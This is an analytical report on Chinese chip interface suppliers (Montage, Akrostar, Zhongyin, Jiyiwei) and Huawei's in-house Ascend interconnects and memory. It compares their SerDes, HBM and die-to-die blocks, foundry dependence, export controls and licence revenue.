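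By early November, Montage was still helping customers test the production version. It expected volume shipments to follow the arrival of standard server processors with PCIe 6, due in 2027. The fourth-quarter orders in the article's title are mostly for additional DDR5 chips, so they don't show that the retimer is selling. A gap of two years or more between samples and volume shipments isn't alarming for Montage, whose fifth-generation RCD took almost as long.

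### Comparison with American retimers

Montage trailed American companies only slightly at the sampling stage. Astera Labs showed its Aries 6 retimer at an Nvidia conference in March 2024, Broadcom announced PCIe 6 retimers on a 5 nm process the same month, and Marvell introduced its own in May. Montage's samples came eight to ten months after these announcements.

The gap in production is longer. Astera Labs was increasing production of Aries 6 by mid-2025. In December 2025, Marvell (2025) announced that server makers had adopted its PCIe 6 retimers in platforms for GPUs and other accelerators and were using its retimer cards in general-purpose servers. If Montage starts volume shipments in 2027, it will be at least a year behind Marvell and about a year and a half behind Astera. These dates are for whole chips, so they don't directly measure the standard lag for licensed PCIe 6.0 blocks.

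Montage's explanation that it is waiting for server processors is reasonable but incomplete. Marvell faced the same wait but still found customers, partly by selling to makers of accelerator platforms, which adopted PCIe 6 before ordinary servers did. American suppliers also benefit from being close to the American companies that design those platforms. Montage's delay could therefore be due more to its customers' schedules than to a weakness in its circuits.

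By the companies' own figures, Montage's retimer tolerates 3 decibels more loss than Marvell's, a factor of 1.4 in voltage. This doesn't establish that Montage has the better receiver, because Montage gives a "link budget" while Marvell gives the channel loss its chip compensates for, and the two companies may count losses in the chip packages differently. Marvell also doesn't give an error rate. A fair comparison would require running both chips on the same lossy channel, at the same temperature and power, and counting errors.

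Marvell's SerDes is made on a 5 nm process, but Montage hasn't said in its product announcements which process its retimer uses. If Montage used an older one, matching Marvell's loss figure would be more impressive, although the chip would probably need more power.

### PCIe 7.0 and Ethernet

Montage planned to tape out engineering samples of a PCIe 7.0 retimer during 2026, and in November still expected to do so by the end of the year. PCIe 7.0 doubles the speed of PCIe 6.0 to 128 GT/s and keeps PAM4, so each symbol lasts 15.6 picoseconds instead of 31.3. A given circuit board also loses much more of the signal at the higher frequency.

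A working PCIe 7.0 SerDes would matter to accelerator designers because it would be slightly faster than the 112G SerDes that connects many accelerators to one another. Montage would still have to adapt it to the protocols and channels used between accelerators. The company has joined the industry group behind one of these protocols, UALink.

An Ethernet retimer would be a more direct step into that market. Montage's 2026 plan includes a tape-out of engineering samples for one but doesn't specify its speed. Montage uses "engineering samples" to mean the first chips made for testing. Its PCIe 6.x retimer needed a separate production tape-out more than a year after its samples appeared. If the PCIe 7.0 retimer follows the same pattern, volume shipments are unlikely before 2029.

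### Foundry, tools and foreign IP

Montage has no factory of its own and describes its manufacturers only as "leading global" foundries. An unsigned investor profile, *Montage Technology (6809.HK)*, names TSMC and mentions others. The profile is weak evidence, but it fits the company's warning about trade tensions. In 2025, most of Montage's main suppliers, customers and licensors of design software were outside mainland China. SMIC could still make some of Montage's simpler chips, but there is no good reason to assume that SMIC makes the PCIe 6.x retimer.

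US controls affect Montage less than they affect accelerator designers. A retimer has far fewer transistors than an accelerator, so Montage should find it much easier to satisfy the January 2025 foundry rule and use a foreign 5 or 7 nm process. The company says trade tensions haven't materially hurt its business, but it lists tighter export controls as a risk.

Montage says it designed its SerDes in-house, and the claim is credible. The company has used successive versions of the SerDes in two generations of retimer and in its newest CXL controller, and it has 583 research and development staff. Its co-founder Stephen Tai led work on Ethernet PHYs and hard-disk read channels at Marvell, now a rival. Read channels recover weak, distorted signals from a magnetic disk, a task similar to a retimer's. Montage has offices in the United States and South Korea, so some of the engineers behind its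 designs may work outside China.

Montage has an in-house SerDes, but it warns that its products involve substantial IP licensing and that it buys third-party rights when it needs them. The Jintide processor is an extreme case, because Montage buys the processor cores from Intel, and the investor profile describes the chips as repackaged Intel Xeons. Jintide's 88 lanes of PCIe 5.0 therefore shouldn't count as evidence for Montage's SerDes.

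### What a retimer proves about accelerators

A retimer is a demanding test of a SerDes. Each of its sixteen lanes runs in both directions and the chip connects to a device on each side, so it contains 32 receivers and 32 transmitters, all of which have to work with equipment that Montage didn't design. An accelerator with a single sixteen-lane PCIe link needs only half as many, and its designers can choose which hosts to support first.

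But a retimer is a small chip with little on it besides the SerDes. Montage can choose the process, metal layers and package to suit the SerDes, and keep its power supply quiet. In an accelerator, the SerDes has to use whatever process and metal layers suit the compute cores. Those cores draw large, sudden currents that disturb the supply and heat the die unevenly. If this noise moved a clock edge by 4 picoseconds, the shift would be 13% of a PCIe 6.0 symbol, on top of the SerDes's existing timing errors. Failure also costs more, because one bad PHY can ruin a large, expensive die.

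A retimer also lacks many of a PCIe controller's functions. It helps set up the link, but it passes packets along without carrying out the requests inside them. Montage's CXL controllers are closer to an accelerator in this respect because they answer a processor's requests and fetch data from DRAM, though they are much smaller and cooler than an AI processor. Montage doesn't offer an HBM PHY or a die-to-die link, so even a perfect SerDes from the company would meet only part of an accelerator designer's needs.

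Moving the SerDes to SMIC would be a separate project. The retimer uses digital signal processing, which typically means that its receiver digitises the incoming voltage and does much of the equalisation in logic. That logic would be the easier part to move, although SMIC's version would probably be larger and use more power than a 5 nm version. Porting the converter, clock circuits and transmitter would probably take longer than porting an LPDDR5X PHY, because a PCIe 6.0 SerDes has far smaller voltage and timing margins. Montage has not announced a SerDes on any SMIC process.

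Montage also has little reason to start licensing. It earns a gross margin of 65.6% on finished interconnect chips, and it depends on foreign customers, foundries and design software. Supplying a SerDes to an accelerator company on the Entity List could endanger those relationships. A Chinese customer without such restrictions might persuade Montage to build a custom block, but the 2025 accounts show no sign of such business.

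Accelerator designers can still benefit from Montage's SerDes without a licence. If they place a Montage retimer close to the accelerator, the accelerator's own PHY only has to drive a few centimetres of circuit board, and the retimer handles the longer route to the host. A PHY that fails on a full-length channel might work well over that short distance. This design requires extra chips, uses more power and adds delay, and the accelerator's PHY must still run at the full PCIe speed.

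## Newer suppliers: Akrostar, Zhongyin and Jiyiwei

Montage keeps its SerDes for its own chips, but several younger Chinese firms, including Akrostar, Zhongyin and Jiyiwei, license theirs. Most of these three firms' advanced blocks appeared after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2022. Akrostar makes the largest claims about domestic processes, with the least evidence. Zhongyin, which already offered a 4 nm LPDDR5X PHY, sent a version for an advanced domestic process to the foundry in March 2026. Jiyiwei earned more from licences in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

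### Akrostar's domestic blocks

Akrostar (芯耀辉), which started in about 2020, claims to cover almost every interface on domestic processes. In December 2024 its chairman, Zeng Keqiang, listed PCIe, SerDes, DDR, HBM, die-to-die links and USB among those it covered. The newest blocks were an HBM3E PHY that runs at 7.2 Gb/s per pin, a UCIe PHY that reaches 32 Gb/s per wire and a 112G SerDes. Zeng said Akrostar had developed and delivered all three that year.

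"Delivered" may only mean that a customer received design files. Zeng didn't name a customer, foundry or node, or give any measurements. A "domestic process" could be anything from 28 nm to SMIC's N+2. He explicitly linked the HBM3E PHY to a domestic process, but his remarks on the UCIe PHY and the 112G SerDes could also describe Chinese designs on foreign processes, which Akrostar also supports.

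If the HBM3E PHY does work on N+2, it is a remarkable result. OPENEDGES announced the same speed for its 7 nm HBM3 PHY in July 2024, almost 16 months after tape-out. Akrostar would have matched that speed within half a year, on a process with far less support for outside designers. This is possible, since Akrostar could have bought memory stacks for testing before the US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but the claim needs a test report to support it.

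At a 2024 forum for AI chip developers, Akrostar's product marketing director, Wang Shangyuan, gave a higher speed for the HBM3E PHY, 8.4 Gb/s, without naming a process. Both figures could be right if the higher one is for a foreign process. The SerDes range Wang gave went up to only 32 Gb/s, so the 112G version may have been newer or less mature.

The UCIe PHY reaches 32 Gb/s per wire only with advanced packaging. A module with 64 data wires in each direction would then carry 64 × 32 ÷ 8 = 256 GB/s each way, so four would carry about 1 TB/s. In an ordinary package the PHY reaches 24 Gb/s, the same as VeriSilicon's. Zeng also claimed that its signals can travel 50 mm, twice the standard's limit of 25 mm. That limit is for ordinary packages, so the PHY presumably runs at 24 Gb/s or less over the longer distance.

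Indirect evidence suggests that Akrostar has working silicon. Zeng said that some of its IP had passed AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests for car chips that requires physical chips. He didn't identify the blocks, and a car chip may need nothing faster than USB or a camera link.

Akrostar also sells standard cells and a memory compiler, software that generates SRAM blocks of a chosen size. These may be as useful to a designer as another PHY, because Western vendors offer few such libraries for SMIC's newer processes. Zeng acknowledged that slow progress in domestic manufacturing makes interface design harder. Designers have to build faster interfaces on the process they already have, which makes each new generation more expensive and difficult to develop.

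Neither Zeng nor Wang mentioned the Synopsys licence that Akrostar reportedly relies on, so customers can't tell from their remarks which blocks depend on it. A prospectus would normally disclose such a dependence, along with the company's revenue and main suppliers, but Akrostar appears not to have published one.

### Four speeds for HBM

Akrostar has several Chinese competitors in HBM. One is MSquare Technology (奎芯科技), which started in 2021 and has offices in Shanghai, Taipei and San Jose. It advertises an HBM3 PHY and controller for a 12 nm process. Another, Zhongyin, lists an HBM3/3E PHY in the business chapter of its draft prospectus on HKEXnews.

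| Supplier | Speed per pin | Bandwidth per stack | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSquare | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 12 nm, foundry not named |
| Akrostar (Zeng) | 7.2 Gb/s | 922 GB/s | Domestic, node not given |
| Akrostar (Wang) | 8.4 Gb/s | 1,075 GB/s | Not named |
| Zhongyin | 9.6 Gb/s | 1,229 GB/s | Not named |

The higher the speed, the vaguer the description of the manufacturing process. This may be innocent, since a PHY on a foreign 4 or 5 nm process should be faster than one at 12 nm. None of the suppliers gave an error rate with its speed, so readers can't use the table to rank their engineering.

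MSquare also has a separate die, the ML100, that could save an accelerator designer from porting an HBM PHY. It holds one HBM3 interface and sixteen UCIe modules. The memory connects to the ML100, and the compute die reaches the memory over UCIe. If each module has 16 wires in each direction at 32 Gb/s per wire, like MSquare's standalone UCIe block, the sixteen modules carry 16 × 16 × 32 ÷ 8 = 1,024 GB/s each way. The memory stack provides 819 GB/s, so the UCIe link shouldn't be the bottleneck.

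The designer would then have to port only a die-to-die PHY to N+2, as with a separate die for the host link, and this is easier than porting HBM3. The extra die adds delay, power use and packaging cost, and an accelerator with six memory stacks would need six extra dies. Buying the memory would still be a problem.

### Zhongyin at 4 nm and at home

Zhongyin (中茵微電子) designs custom chips for other companies, arranges their manufacture and licenses its own interface designs. It started in Nanjing in February 2021, and Samsung certified it as a design and IP partner in 2024, according to the history chapter of its prospectus on HKEXnews. It moved its headquarters to Beijing in 2025 to work more on advanced Chinese manufacturing processes, and applied to list in Hong Kong in March 2026.

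A company applying for a listing has to separate what it sells from what it is still developing, at least in the passages on risks and recent events. The table shows what Zhongyin had disclosed about each block by March 2026.

| Block | Foreign or unnamed process | Domestic process |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X PHY | Offered for licence at 4 nm | Sent for tape-out, March 2026 |
| 112G die-to-die link | Delivered to customers at 4 nm, 2025 | None announced |
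| 112G long-reach SerDes | In the catalogue, no process given | In development |
| HBM3/3E PHY | In the catalogue, no process given | None announced |
| ONFI 5.1 | None announced | Licensed to one customer |
| LPDDR6 | Early research, no process given | None announced |

Samsung probably makes Zhongyin's 4 nm blocks. Zhongyin doesn't name its domestic foundry or give the node for any of the domestic blocks. It describes the LPDDR5X process as "advanced" and the long-reach SerDes process as the most advanced available in China. ONFI, which connects a controller to flash memory, runs at less than half the speed of LPDDR5X and is much easier to design as a result.

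The two LPDDR5X versions allow a rare measurement of one firm's delay between a foreign and a domestic process. Zhongyin says it licenses blocks after validating them, so the 4 nm PHY had presumably worked in silicon by March 2026. The domestic version went to the foundry that month and, on a typical porting schedule, would be proven between November 2026 and July 2027, so the delay is at least 8 to 16 months.

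The delay is probably longer. Zhongyin put several unnamed interface blocks for advanced processes on the market in 2024. If the 4 nm LPDDR5X PHY was one of them, the delay is between 23 months (December 2024 to November 2026) and 42 months (January 2024 to July 2027). A failed first chip would add 9 to 18 months to any of these figures.

Some of that delay was a commercial choice. Zhongyin had a Samsung partnership and a large customer to serve in 2024, and it had less reason to pay for a domestic version until US rules made it harder to manufacture Chinese AI chips abroad. The time customers waited for the domestic PHY is therefore not a measure of how long the porting took.

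Zhongyin's next domestic port could go faster. The company is helping a domestic foundry develop "foundation IP", the logic cells and memories that every larger block needs. By March 2026 it had powered up and tested the first chip from that work. The collaboration should give its engineers early knowledge of the process rules and some influence over the cells they later depend on. Zhongyin says its development projects usually take 90 to 540 days. The top of that range, about 18 months, is close to the most optimistic estimate for porting an LPDDR5X PHY.

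Zhongyin's working 112G die-to-die link can't replace the long-reach SerDes that links between accelerators need. The die-to-die link is an all-analogue circuit, while the long-reach design uses digital signal processing, so the two are largely different products. The die-to-die link isn't a ready substitute for UCIe either, since Zhongyin still lists better UCIe compatibility as a goal.

Zhongyin designed a 4 nm AI server chip that uses its 112G link to join several dies, at a stated speed of 224 GB/s. That would take sixteen lanes if the figure covers one direction (16 × 112 ÷ 8), or eight if Zhongyin added both directions together. The chip also has an HBM3 interface with 819.2 GB/s of bandwidth, which equals one stack running at the standard's full speed. Zhongyin says the die-to-die link uses its own technology but doesn't say who designed the HBM3 PHY. It regularly uses other companies'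 IP in customers' chips, so this chip isn't good evidence that its own HBM block has been used.

### Zhongyin's customers and suppliers

Zhongyin's revenue grew from 74.8 million yuan in 2023 to 484.2 million in 2025, according to the summary of its prospectus on HKEXnews. Licences brought in 12.0 million yuan in 2023, 92.7 million in 2024 and 43.4 million in 2025. The company attributes the 2025 fall to projects moving from design into production. Licences made up 9% of revenue that year but 27% of gross profit, because a finished design costs little to license again.

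Almost all the licence revenue each year came from one customer. In 2025 it was Customer J, an unlisted Chinese server supplier that bought only licences. It paid 34.7 million yuan, 80% of that year's licence revenue.

The customer tables support a similar conclusion for 2024. Customer B, which makes AI chips for use outside data centres, was the only one of the five largest customers to buy licences that year. Customers outside the top five paid 16.7 million yuan in total. Even if all of that was for licences, Customer B must have paid at least 76.0 million of the 92.7 million yuan spent on licences, or 82%.

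Customer J's purchase is better evidence of demand for the interfaces themselves than Customer B's. Customer B also hired Zhongyin to design its chips and arrange their manufacture, so it may have taken Zhongyin's blocks along with those services. Customer J presumably had its own engineers or another design house, and could have chosen another supplier's IP. Zhongyin doesn't say which block J licensed. It may have been the 4 nm die-to-die link, since Zhongyin names that as a source of income in 2025.

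Zhongyin has bought a good deal of Western IP too. In 2023 it paid 23.5 million yuan for IP to a Nasdaq-listed group that sells design software and IP, which could be either Synopsys or Cadence. That was nearly twice what Zhongyin earned from its own licences. The group dropped out of Zhongyin's five largest suppliers in 2024, so Zhongyin can't have paid it more than 7.5 million yuan that year. Zhongyin may have begun to replace Western blocks, or it may just have already paid for the ones it needed.

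Zhongyin's manufacturing purchases also changed. A chipmaker listed in South Korea, almost certainly Samsung, supplied 107.7 million yuan of materials in 2024, nearly half of all purchases. In 2025 it was no longer among the top five suppliers, so its sales to Zhongyin were below 14.3 million yuan. Purchases from a chip manufacturer listed in Shanghai rose from 8.9 million to 21.4 million yuan. The figures fit a move towards domestic foundries, but Zhongyin also spent 28.9 million yuan in 2025 through an agent for a foundry it doesn't name.

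Zhongyin says that one of its foundry partners is on a US export control list. This is most likely SMIC. Zhongyin's sanctions lawyers concluded that the company doesn't break US rules by buying from this foundry or by using American software and IP in some of its AI chip projects. If the rules change, Zhongyin could need other design tools and another source of wafers.

Zhongyin lost 163.5 million yuan in 2025, when it spent 239.0 million on research and development. In January 2026 it completed a funding round of 416 million yuan, which would last about two and a half years at 2025's rate of operating cash outflow. Funds tied to the Beijing government supplied part of the money. Another investor was a fund that Huawei's investment company, Hubble, manages jointly with a Shenzhen firm, though this doesn't show that Huawei uses Zhongyin's IP.

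### Jiyiwei

Like Montage, Jiyiwei (集益威) sells high-speed interconnect chips, and it also licenses the IP behind such chips and designs custom ones. Its application to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, entered review in the summer of 2026, and the company answered the exchange's first questions on 8 November. It hopes to raise about 3 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *集益威科创板IPO首轮问询回复披露，上交所追问研发人员入职时间、高管变动* (2026) ("Jiyiwei publishes its first reply to the exchange, which asked about research staff and executive changes"). Most of the money would go to interconnect chips for AI and data centres, custom chips built on its own IP, and longer-term research.

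Jiyiwei's revenue rose from 16.5 million yuan in 2023 to 389 million in 2025, and it made its first annual profit of the period, 12.6 million yuan. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of 282 million yuan and a profit of 62.2 million. VeriSilicon, listed in Shanghai as 芯原股份, had revenue of 3.15 billion yuan in 2025, about eight times Jiyiwei's.

Licences drove much of Jiyiwei's latest growth. They made up 21.8% of revenue from its main business in 2025 and 49.5% in the first half of 2026, according to 北京商报's *集益威科创板IPO背后* (2026) ("Behind Jiyiwei's STAR Market IPO"). That works out at about 85 million yuan in 2025 and 140 million in the following six months.

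Jiyiwei's chip sales make its licence revenue more convincing. It sold about 278 million yuan of interconnect and custom chips in 2025, and it says its planned custom chips are products of its own interconnect IP. If the chips already on sale also contain that IP, customers have been testing it in working hardware, as Montage's customers do. The revenue figures can't show which SerDes speeds those customers use or which foundry makes the chips.

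Jiyiwei's cash flow is less reassuring than its profit. Its operations used 173 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after producing 88 million in 2025. A lawyer told 北京商报 that a fast-growing company often pays for supplies and research before its customers pay their bills. This may well explain Jiyiwei's outflow, but it also means that some of its licence revenue could be money customers still owe. Zhongyin's contracts carry less of this risk because it usually asks for full payment in advance.

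Jiyiwei's customer base is narrow but widening. Its five largest customers accounted for all of its revenue in 2023, 91.6% in 2025 and 76.2% in the first half of 2026. Jiyiwei told the exchange that this concentration is normal in its industry because a few companies dominate AI processors, data centre equipment and optical modules, and Zhongyin makes the same argument. This is a fair description of the market, but losing a large customer would still be damaging.

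The exchange also asked about Jiyiwei's engineers. In June 2026, 48 of its 128 research staff had been there for less than two years. This is unsurprising because the team had grown by 62% since the end of 2023, and Jiyiwei says the newcomers have suitable training and experience. The team's small size is probably more important for a licensee. Montage has more than four times as many research staff, and Jiyiwei's engineers have to support existing licensees and develop the company's own chips while they design the next SerDes.

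### What the licence revenue shows

Zhongyin and Jiyiwei together earned about 128 million yuan ($18 million) from licences in 2025. Synopsys' IP revenue that year, which covers more than interfaces, was nearly a hundred times as much. The Jiyiwei licence figures in the table below are calculated from its revenue and percentage shares.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
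| Zhongyin, licences | 12.0 | 92.7 | 43.4 | – |
| Zhongyin, research and development | 90.9 | 175.5 | 239.0 | – |
| Jiyiwei, licences | 3.1 | 74 | 85 | 140 |
| Jiyiwei, research and development | 128 | 184 | 156 | 103 |

Neither company's licence fees covered its research spending in any full year. The comparison is slightly unfair, because both also spend research money on things other than licensed blocks. Still, they depend on chip sales, design work and investors to fund the next generation of interfaces. Jiyiwei's licence revenue exceeded its research spending in the first half of 2026, but the sums are small enough that one or two large contracts could account for that.

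The totals are also a poor guide to independence from foreign factories, because a licence for a Samsung 4 nm block counts the same as one for a block on N+2. Zhongyin describes only one domestic-process licence, for the flash memory interface, and the block it names as earning money in 2025 is the 4 nm die-to-die link. Its accounts are therefore better evidence that Chinese customers will pay for Chinese interface designs than that those designs are used on Chinese processes.

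Royalties would give a clearer picture, but Zhongyin, whose contracts can include them, reports them together with licence fees. Its customers usually pay most of the fee long before they have a product. If it takes 10 to 18 months to go from licence to wafers, the blocks Jiyiwei licensed in the first half of 2026 would appear in finished chips between November 2026 and December 2027.

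## Huawei: a designer that builds its own interfaces

Huawei has designed AI accelerators under US restrictions since 2019, and it has developed its own accelerator link, switches and optical modules rather than wait for suppliers like these. It also says it has its own high-bandwidth memory. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 systems that each join up to 384 accelerators. Other chip designers can read the link's specification, but Huawei doesn't appear to license the circuits that implement it.

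### From the Entity List to SMIC

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing cut Huawei off from American design software and IP, but TSMC could still make its chips. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 accelerator that August. In 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

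Huawei took almost three years to show that it had a replacement. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC made on its N+2 process. The Ascend 910B accelerator came into use at about the same time, followed by the 910C, which puts two dies in one package.

SMIC didn't make all of these accelerators. TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B in 2024. Such dies apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. In 2025 TechInsights also found TSMC dies in 910C samples. The 910C is therefore good evidence that Huawei can design fast interfaces, but weaker evidence that its interfaces work on a SMIC process. If SMIC also made some of the dies, as many reports suggest, Huawei must have produced separate PHY layouts for the two foundries.

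Huawei responded to its manufacturing limits by connecting more chips. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that research on Huawei's UnifiedBus link began in 2019. He tied the work directly to the company's lack of access to advanced manufacturing processes.

### Ascend interfaces since 2019

"T" in the table marks a teardown finding. The other details come from Huawei, press reports of its specifications or papers on its machines. Figures for the two 950 chips are from Huawei's 2025 plan.

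| Chip | Launch | Foundry and process | Memory | Host interface | Links to other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | August 2019 | TSMC, 7 nm with EUV | HBM2, 1.2 TB/s | PCIe 4.0 x16 | 90 GB/s, possibly one way |
| Ascend 910B | By 2023 | TSMC 7 nm in an opened sample (T); SMIC 7 nm class reported | 64 GB, 1.6 TB/s | PCIe | About 400 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | TSMC 7 nm in opened samples (T); SMIC 7 nm class reported | HBM2E (T), 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | UnifiedBus in CloudMatrix 384 | About 800 GB/s |
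| Ascend 950PR | On sale by September 2026 | Not published | HiBL 1.0, 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | UnifiedBus in large systems | 2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | First cluster November 2026 | Not published | HiZQ 2.0, 144 GB, 4 TB/s | UnifiedBus | 2 TB/s |

The 800 GB/s for the 910C follows from Xu's statement that the 950's 2 TB/s is 2.5 times as much. TechInsights found HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix in the samples it opened, and the chip's memory speed is consistent with that. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 3.2 TB/s, which eight stacks would supply at 400 GB/s each. With 1,024 data pins per stack, each pin would run at about 3.1 Gb/s, a normal speed for HBM2E.

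Huawei's two 950 chips use the same compute die with different memory. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and the first stage of inference, when a model reads the prompt. The 950DT is for training and for generating the answer, which needs more memory bandwidth. Xu said every new chip would have more memory and twice the bandwidth of its predecessor, but the planned 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C and half its bandwidth.

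The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in the fourth. In September, Xu told reporters that the 950PR was on the market in limited quantities. Customers were still testing 950DT systems, and he expected volume supply at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) ("Eric Xu: Huawei's Ascend has overtaken Nvidia's share in China"). ServerNews reported in *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) ("Huawei presents the first 'export' AI cluster built on Ascend 950DT accelerators") that the first 950DT cluster began operating in November.

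Huawei had already announced that commercial use of Ascend 950 systems would start on 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Some early systems may have used the 950PR, which Huawei had planned to sell in servers as well as on cards. These dates make the 950PR the safer choice for the newest Ascend chip shipping in 2026.

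### The SerDes behind the links

Huawei's Canadian engineers published some of its best SerDes measurements. At the 2021 ISSCC circuits conference, they reported a 7 nm transceiver that ran at 116 Gb/s over a channel with 45 decibels of loss. TSMC probably made the chip, because SMIC's 7 nm-class process was still immature. The result shows that Huawei had a strong long-reach design by about the time it lost access to TSMC, but not how well that design works when SMIC makes it.

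The products give some clues about later versions. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describes seven UnifiedBus transceivers on each die of the 910C. The fourteen transceivers on the chip's two dies share 800 GB/s, or about 57 GB/s each. If that total counts both directions, each transceiver sends about 230 Gb/s. Four lanes at 56 Gb/s or two at 112 Gb/s would provide nearly that much.

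The Ascend 950 probably uses a 112G SerDes. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a description of a Huawei data centre design, gives each accelerator 72 UnifiedBus lanes. If the 950 has the same number and its 2 TB/s counts both directions, the speed of each lane is:

1,000 GB/s × 8 ÷ 72 = 111 Gb/s

This result would be important if SMIC makes the part of the chip that contains the SerDes. In 2025, Xu described Huawei's strategy as building systems with processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland", which suggests domestic manufacture. But the estimate depends on the lane count, and Huawei hasn't published an error rate, channel loss or power figure for the 950's SerDes. A teardown could reveal the foundry and the lane count, but an outside laboratory would need a working system to measure the error rate.

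A separate link called SIO joins the two dies inside the 910C's package. *StrataCL* (2026), which describes communication software for Huawei's systems, gives its total bandwidth as up to 540 GB/s. Each die has 1.6 TB/s to its own memory, which is a good reason to keep data on the die that uses it. Zuo and colleagues do this by placing one expert on each die when they run DeepSeek-R1, a large model with many specialised subnetworks called experts.

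### One protocol for every connection

UnifiedBus connects accelerators to one another, to host processors and to shared memory. A conventional AI server uses PCIe for the host, NVLink between Nvidia accelerators, and InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers. With UnifiedBus, an accelerator can read or write another device's memory directly, or send it a message. *UB-Mesh* describes a controller that Huawei can use in its accelerators, processors and switches, so its engineers have fewer blocks to design and port.

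A common protocol also removes some data copying. In a storage system that uses PCIe and Ethernet, an accelerator's request to a shared pool of solid-state drives takes five data transfers. Huawei says that its OceanStor M900 needs one and that this cuts the delay by more than half, according to 李 (2026) in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* ("Huawei's Ascend 960 SuperPoD arrives early, with double the performance and Nvidia in its sights").

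Xu gave Huawei's latency as 2.1 microseconds for communication between accelerators in different cabinets. 中国电子报 (2026), reporting on a paper by the head of Huawei's chip business, gave less than 150 nanoseconds for access across nodes. The shorter time probably covers only one step of the journey. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through optical fibre, so in 150 nanoseconds it could cover only 30 metres, even with no time spent in switches, while Huawei quotes a range of over 200 metres for its links. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, told reporters that a packet takes about 150 nanoseconds to cross from the network inside a system to the one between systems.

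### Designing both ends of a link

A company that sells a PCIe PHY has to support other companies' hosts and circuit boards at speeds fixed by the standard. If its SerDes reached only 80% of the PCIe 6.0 rate, the link would have to fall back to PCIe 5.0, which runs at half the speed, and the company couldn't sell the block as PCIe 6.0.

Huawei has more freedom because it designs the chips at both ends of the link. If its SerDes reached only 90 Gb/s per lane instead of 112, it could run the link at that speed and use 90 lanes instead of 72 to get about the same bandwidth. The extra lanes would take more die area and power, but the product would still work. Huawei can also choose its own error correction, and it only has to test each link with its own chips and a limited set of cables.

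Huawei still needs standard interfaces to connect its systems to other companies' equipment. CloudMatrix 384 uses Ethernet to connect to the rest of the data centre and to link one system to another. Accelerator cards for ordinary servers would normally need PCIe. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes another 910C platform that uses HCCS (an older name for Huawei's accelerator links) inside the system and a conventional networking method outside it.

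Huawei also has to supply the chips at both ends of the link. At its September 2026 conference it presented 11 chips for UnifiedBus systems, including general processors, accelerators, two kinds of switch, optical interfaces, storage controllers and management chips. A smaller company could avoid PCIe in the same way only if it designed most of these itself or found partners willing to adopt its link.

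### Huawei's memory

Memory is the least certain part of Huawei's interface work. Xu described HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 as proprietary HBM and said HiBL would be more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E. Wccftech's *Huawei showcases its highly competitive AI chip roadmap* gives HiBL's bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s. Huawei hasn't said who makes the DRAM dies or how many stacks each accelerator uses. "Proprietary" could mean that Huawei designed the interface and package while another company made the DRAM.

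HiZQ's speed per pin depends on the number of stacks. If the 950DT has four stacks with ordinary 1,024-bit interfaces, each holds 36 GB and carries 1 TB/s, or 7.8 Gb/s per pin, which would need an HBM3E-class PHY. Six stacks would hold 24 GB each and run at only 5.2 Gb/s per pin, slower than HBM3's standard maximum. A wider interface would lower the speed per pin further.

A private memory design gives Huawei the same flexibility as a private link. Huawei can match the PHY to one kind of memory and accept lower speed for better yield or lower cost, as it seems to have done with HiBL. A PHY supplier like Innosilicon has to work with stacks from several DRAM makers. Huawei still needs DRAM dies, vertical connections through them and accurate stacking, however. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* called the in-house HBM plan a bold claim.

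A 950DT cluster is running, which is good evidence that HiZQ, or a substitute for it, works in a product. It doesn't show who made the memory or how much of it Huawei can get. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 with an announced 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s. That bandwidth is 2.4 times what Huawei planned for the 950DT, so it will need more stacks, faster pins or both.

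### CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors over UnifiedBus. Huawei Cloud rents it out as a service built on the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. "SuperPoD" is Huawei's term for a group of accelerators that share one fast network and work like a single computer.

The machine fills 16 racks, of which twelve hold the 48 compute nodes and four hold only switches. Each node has eight accelerators, four processors and seven switch chips. The switch racks contain another 112 switch chips, bringing the total to 448, more than one for every accelerator. Each node has 112 links to the switch racks, so the 48 nodes have 5,376 in total. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node, and that going between nodes adds less than a microsecond of delay.

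This design makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. A model that would fit on a few powerful accelerators can run across dozens of weaker ones if the network is fast enough. Fast links also let the chips share memory, but they don't make each calculation more efficient, so the machine needs more power and more parts for the same work.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system used about 560 kW, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72. It had about 1.7 times the Nvidia system's computing power, so each calculation took about 2.3 times the energy. SemiAnalysis also counted 6,912 optical modules in it, while the Nvidia system used copper for the links between its accelerators. The system is a reasonable choice for a customer in China who has plenty of electricity and can't buy the Nvidia machine, but a customer who could buy either would do better with Nvidia's.

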